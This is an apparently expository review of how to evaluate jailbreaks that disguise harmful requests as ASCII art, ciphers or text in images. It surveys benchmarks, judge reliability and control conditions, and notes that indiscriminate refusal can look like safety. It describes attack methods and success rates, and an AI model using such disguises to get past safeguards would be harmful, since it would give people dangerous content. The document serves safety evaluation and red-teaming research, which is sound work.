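If a model can barely read ASCII art without help from context, it probably relies heavily on inference when it gives harmful answers to requests disguised as ASCII art. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) measures this reading ability with 3,526 pictures made by human artists. The model chooses what each picture shows from four options. The wrong options come from the same group as the right one, such as other animals for a picture of an animal. Annotators removed any words from the pictures that might give away the answer.

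Three people averaged 98.3% on samples of 100 pictures, and random guessing would score 25%. The models received each picture as typed characters, as an image of those characters, or as both:

| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% | 36.7% |

With a correction for guessing (g = 0.25), GPT-5's estimated p is 41% from text and 84% from images. The options alone seem to provide few clues to the answer, since several weaker models scored within a point or two of 25% on the text version.

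Jia and colleagues suggest that language models struggle with the text version because they process characters in chunks along each line, which breaks up a picture's vertical structure. With images, a model may focus on the small characters and miss the large shape. Reducing the resolution raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35% to 52%, much as shrinking the images helped GPT-4o recognise large words made of small ones. Training the Qwen model's image encoder raised accuracy to 75%, but training only its language model left accuracy at 36%, so the main difficulty for this model was in the encoder.

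*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 5,135 pictures in 752 classes, again with four options per question. Averaged over classes, GPT-4o scored 80% from text and 82% from images. Its image score is almost the same as on ASCIIEval, but its text score is nearly twice as high. Easier options would probably raise both scores, so they don't readily explain the difference. Words or familiar strings of characters left in the pictures might help more with text, although Luo and colleagues also cleaned their data. Two benchmarks that seem to test the same skill can therefore give very different estimates of how well a model reads.

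Recognising a drawing of a cat is also different from reading a word spelled out in large letters. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, tested the latter while looking for new CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Each puzzle was a random string of 7 to 15 letters and digits, drawn in one of more than 50 styles, so neither spelling nor context could help. No model solved a single puzzle from text, and the best result from images was 0.16%, by Gemini 3 Flash Preview. (With 500 puzzles, even one success would be 0.2%, so the exact figure is doubtful.)

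Scores for partial matches are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers averaged 39% similarity to the correct string from text and 55% from images, where 100% is a perfect match. GPT-5.2's averaged 12.5% and 28%. Two unrelated random strings of this length would have a similarity of very roughly 10% to 20%, because they would share a character or two in the right order. All the other models' scores from text are in that range, so there is little sign that they read anything. Chong had no figures for people but, based on anecdotal evidence, describes the puzzles as easy to read.

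Whole-string scores hide partial reading, as they did with DeepSeek-OCR's transcriptions of random letters. A model that got each character right 55% of the time would get only about 0.14% of 11-character strings entirely right. But a model can often identify an English word from half its letters and the surrounding sentence. The hidden letters may therefore have contributed to a harmful answer even if the model scores near zero on random strings, though such scores make it unlikely that models of early 2026 read disguised words in full from typed ASCII art.

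### Scoring decoding and refusal separately

Maskey and colleagues encrypted 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful answers with each of nine ciphers. They asked models to decrypt the texts, not to follow them. Decryption has one correct answer, so a tester can score it exactly. They then treated the difference in accuracy between harmless and harmful texts as a measure of refusal:

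refusal = decryption accuracy on harmless texts − decryption accuracy on harmful texts

On the four easiest ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 71% on harmless texts and 46% on harmful instructions. GPT-4o averaged 48% and 42%.

The subtraction works only if the two kinds of text are equally easy to decode. Models decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, so a difference in style or familiarity could be mistaken for refusal or hide it. The separate results for each cipher suggest that decoding errors account for some of the difference. With the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and the average similarity of its answers to the correct text fell from 100% to 70%. Outright refusals on about a third of the harmful texts would produce both drops. With Atbash, another simple letter-substitution cipher, exact matches fell by almost as much, from 90% to 58%, but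 similarity fell only from 99% to 92%, so most of the additional failures must have been decryptions with small errors.

The measure also can't detect refusal when a model can't decode the cipher. All five models scored close to zero on the Bacon cipher with both harmless and harmful texts, so the difference was close to zero too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* deals with both problems by measuring decoding and refusal separately on both kinds of request. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, decoding ability differed by no more than 2 percentage points between harmless and harmful requests, so differences in refusal in those cases can't be due to the models decoding one kind better.

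*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) also tests comprehension separately from the model's reply, using harmful requests written in another script. It concludes that models can recover the meaning of these requests but fail to act on it. Such a test can show that a model is able to recover the meaning, and it is stronger evidence of this than a fluent harmful answer. But the model may still rely on inference when it answers an ordinary request.

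### When the visible text reveals the danger

Refusals can be as hard to interpret as harmful answers. If a tester pairs a harmful image with a question that is harmful on its own, a model can refuse without using the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this visual safety information leakage in *VLSBench*, and define it as a case where a safety judge would classify the pair as unsafe from the text alone.

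They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to judge four sets of image safety tests with and without the images:

| Test set | Unsafe with the image | Also unsafe from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailbreakV | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench (image questions) | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

In every set, the text alone was enough for at least 97% of the pairs that the judge classified as unsafe. Leakage also explains why safety training without images worked about as well on such tests as training with them. Text-only training raised the share of safe responses from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, from 51% to 96% on SafeBench and from 25% to nearly 100% on VLSafe.

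Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which has 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the image. Text-only training raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's safety rate on this set from 7% to 14%, while methods that used images raised it to between 21% and 35%. But text-only training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate from 14% to 67%, close to the 78% it reached after training with images. Either that model had learned to connect the images with its safety training, or it had become more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't distinguish between these explanations because all its pairs are unsafe, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

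Another reason for caution is that a model can score higher on safety when it doesn't receive the dangerous part of the input. Removing the images from 200 of the pairs left only harmless questions, yet Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, and its outright refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. Some of the refusals may have been complaints that there was no image.

Researchers have since built several tests to deal with these problems. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes a benchmark of everyday dangers whose questions reveal nothing about the image. Models did worse without the images, especially in the unsafe cases, as expected if the answers depend on the images. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs that differ by one word or one small edit to the image. Models must also say what the image shows, which separates those that miss a hazard from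 those that notice it and carry on. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), an audit of five sets of safety tests, points out that an image's identity or pixel statistics can give away the correct label, as can the wording.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models, varying the image and the question independently. When the question was directly harmful, the image usually made little difference. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.8% of the time without an image, 97.0% with a blank one and 96.8% with a harmful one. When a harmful image came with a harmless, unrelated question, the models refused only 4% to 42% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text.

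The low rates on harmless questions only weakly support this, because answering an unrelated harmless question is usually right, even if the model recognises the harmful image. A better test is their neutral question, which asks for the steps for performing the activity in the image, so only the image can make the request harmful. The models refused 10% to 93% of the time when the image was a harmful picture and 62% to 100% when it contained harmful words. The image evidently affected refusals when the request depended on it, and for most models written words had a much larger effect than pictures.

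The image may also help a model avoid refusing safe requests. *HazardArena* (2026) tests a safety judge for robots on matched safe and unsafe scenes. The judge caught most unsafe cases from the text alone, but adding the image cut its false alarms on safe scenes from 30% to 15% with a smaller model and from 25% to 14% with a larger one. A test with only unsafe scenes would not have shown this benefit.

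### Which request did the answer fulfil?

A judge can put an answer in the wrong column of the outcome table. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the dangers of detergent. A simple judge that looks for standard refusal phrases found none and scored the attempt as a success.

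More sophisticated judges also disagree. For one method of attack, Davis and colleagues obtained success rates from 6% to 88% on the basis of the same instructions, just by changing which language model acted as the judge. Their alternative is a semantic reconstruction game, in which the judge has to work out from a response which request it answers:

1. A language model receives only the response and reconstructs the request that its content would fulfil. It leaves out anything that the response merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing remains, the attempt counts as a failure.
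2. The language model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. For each decoy, a new query presents the original request alongside the reconstruction and the decoy, in random order. The language model picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. The attempt counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

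With the game, the range of success rates for the same attack shrank from 82 points to 12. On refusals, the game's average error against human labels was at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.30 for a widely used scoring rubric.

Davis and colleagues also derive how the results relate to the true success rate. Let q be the share of comparisons that the reconstruction wins, p₁ the probability that a correct reconstruction wins and p₀ the probability that an incorrect one does. The share of correct reconstructions is then

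r = (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

If a correct reconstruction always wins, p₁ is 1, and this is the correction for guessing with p₀ as the guess rate. However, a response can fulfil a request without revealing what it was, or reveal the request without fulfilling it. If the former happens for at most a share α of fulfilling responses, and the latter for at most a share β of the others, the true success rate φ lies within these limits:

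(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ r / (1 − α)

Suppose q is 0.45, p₁ is 0.95 and p₀ is 0.05, so r is 0.44. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.05, the true rate is between 42% and 63%. This range extends further above r than below it because, in practice, the game produces few false positives but misses many harmful answers that are too brief or incomplete to reconstruct.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six other judging methods on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels for 92% and 95% of responses, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attempts as successes. JADES ranked first on both sets, which is more convincing than ranking first only on its own developers' data, because one of the sets came from the developers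 of a rival method.

A measured success rate can be close to the true rate even when many individual judgments are wrong. In one set of 330 responses, people counted 73 successes, or 22%. Mu's figures imply that the method from JailbreakBench counted about 85, or 26%. About 30 of those, more than a third, were failures, and the method missed about 18 real successes. A tester who then sorted the supposed successes by how the model had understood the request would include those failures and leave out the missed successes.

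It helps to divide the column for other answers into finer categories. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide failed attempts into refusals and responses that are irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect. They found that judges based on GPT-4 overstated the success rate by 27% on average. In one of their examples, the request was about physical assault, but the response discussed assault on the internet. A judge looking for harmful content would accept that response.

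None of these methods shows how the model understood the request. Liu and colleagues define an irrelevant response partly by the model's failure to detect the harmful intent, but a model that detected the intent and changed the subject could produce the same text. A judge can tell which request the response answers, but the tester needs other test conditions to find out whether the model read that request or inferred it.

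### Four controls

The simplest control is to delete the hidden part and leave the visible words unchanged. This corresponds to measuring blind accuracy, and any harmful answers that match the original request must come from inference or luck. If the model from the invented example gave 30 harmful answers in this condition, then, apart from random variation, at least 10 of its original 40 would have depended on the hidden part. The other 30 could have come from either reading the hidden part or inference.

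A test is more informative if it also replaces the hidden word with a harmless one in the same format. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) makes this kind of comparison by pairing the same typed question with an image that has either a dangerous activity or a recipe for pizza dough written in it. A model that switches to the harmless topic has read the replacement. One that still gives the harmful answer has followed the visible words, and one that refuses may be reacting to those words or to the format. The rate at which a model refuses harmless versions is also the false-alarm rate needed for signal detection analysis.

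Carrier sentences, the visible text around the hidden word, should make that word hard to predict. "Write a paragraph about ▒▒▒▒" provides almost no clues, while the sentence about opening something without its key makes the word easy to guess. The tester should check how well both people and the tested model can predict the word from the visible text alone. Some harmful requests are difficult to phrase this way, because words such as "make" or "steal" already narrow the possibilities.

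The tester also needs to measure recognition in the same format, with hidden text of the same style, length and size. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) tested whether models would disclose personal information. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90% of cases when the information was plain text and 61% when it was in an image. For GPT-5.2 the rates were 67% and 38%. The paper attributes the difference to greater caution with images, but the models may also have failed to read some of them. Asking the models to transcribe harmless text in the same images would help to separate these explanations. If the text were harmful, a model might refuse to transcribe words it had read correctly, and the tester could mistake the refusal for a failure to read.

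These invented results, each out of 100 trials, show how the controls could distinguish two models with the same attack success rate:

| Condition | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disguised request | Harmful answers | 40 | 40 |
| Hidden word deleted | Harmful answers | 36 | 3 |
| Harmless word in its place | Harmful answers | 33 | 1 |
| Unpredictable carrier sentence | Harmful answers | 5 | 38 |
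| Recognition test, same format | Words recognised | 15 | 95 |

Model A rarely reads the hidden words and gives nearly as many harmful answers without them, so its developer should first fix how it responds to the visible text. Model B reads almost all of them and still gives harmful answers to about 40% of the requests, so its safeguard needs to cover disguised text.

### Does it matter how the model understood?

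A model's answer does the same harm whether the model read the request or guessed it. On this view, the raw attack success rate is the figure that matters, and the distinction between reading and inference has no practical importance.

This is a good argument if the question is how often a particular way of asking produces a harmful answer. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that, and should count the 25 inferred answers in the invented example as heavily as the 15 that followed reading. Some remedies also work regardless of how the model understood the request. Maskey and colleagues tested Llama Guard as a filter on GPT-4o. Without the filter, GPT-4o exactly decrypted 47% of the encrypted openings of harmful answers. The figure was 48% when the filter checked only the encrypted input, but fell to 12% when it checked the output, and accuracy on harmless texts hardly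 changed.

The raw rate doesn't show whether the disguise caused the harm, which safeguard failed or what will happen when the model changes. If deleting the hidden words leaves the rate at 40%, the disguise has added no measurable risk, and blocking disguised text would do little good. A model can also seem safe only because it can't read most of the requests. The model that read 10 of the 100 requests and gave harmful answers to nine had an attack success rate of 9%. If its developer improved its reading so that it understood all 100, and the safeguard stayed the same, the rate would rise to 90%.
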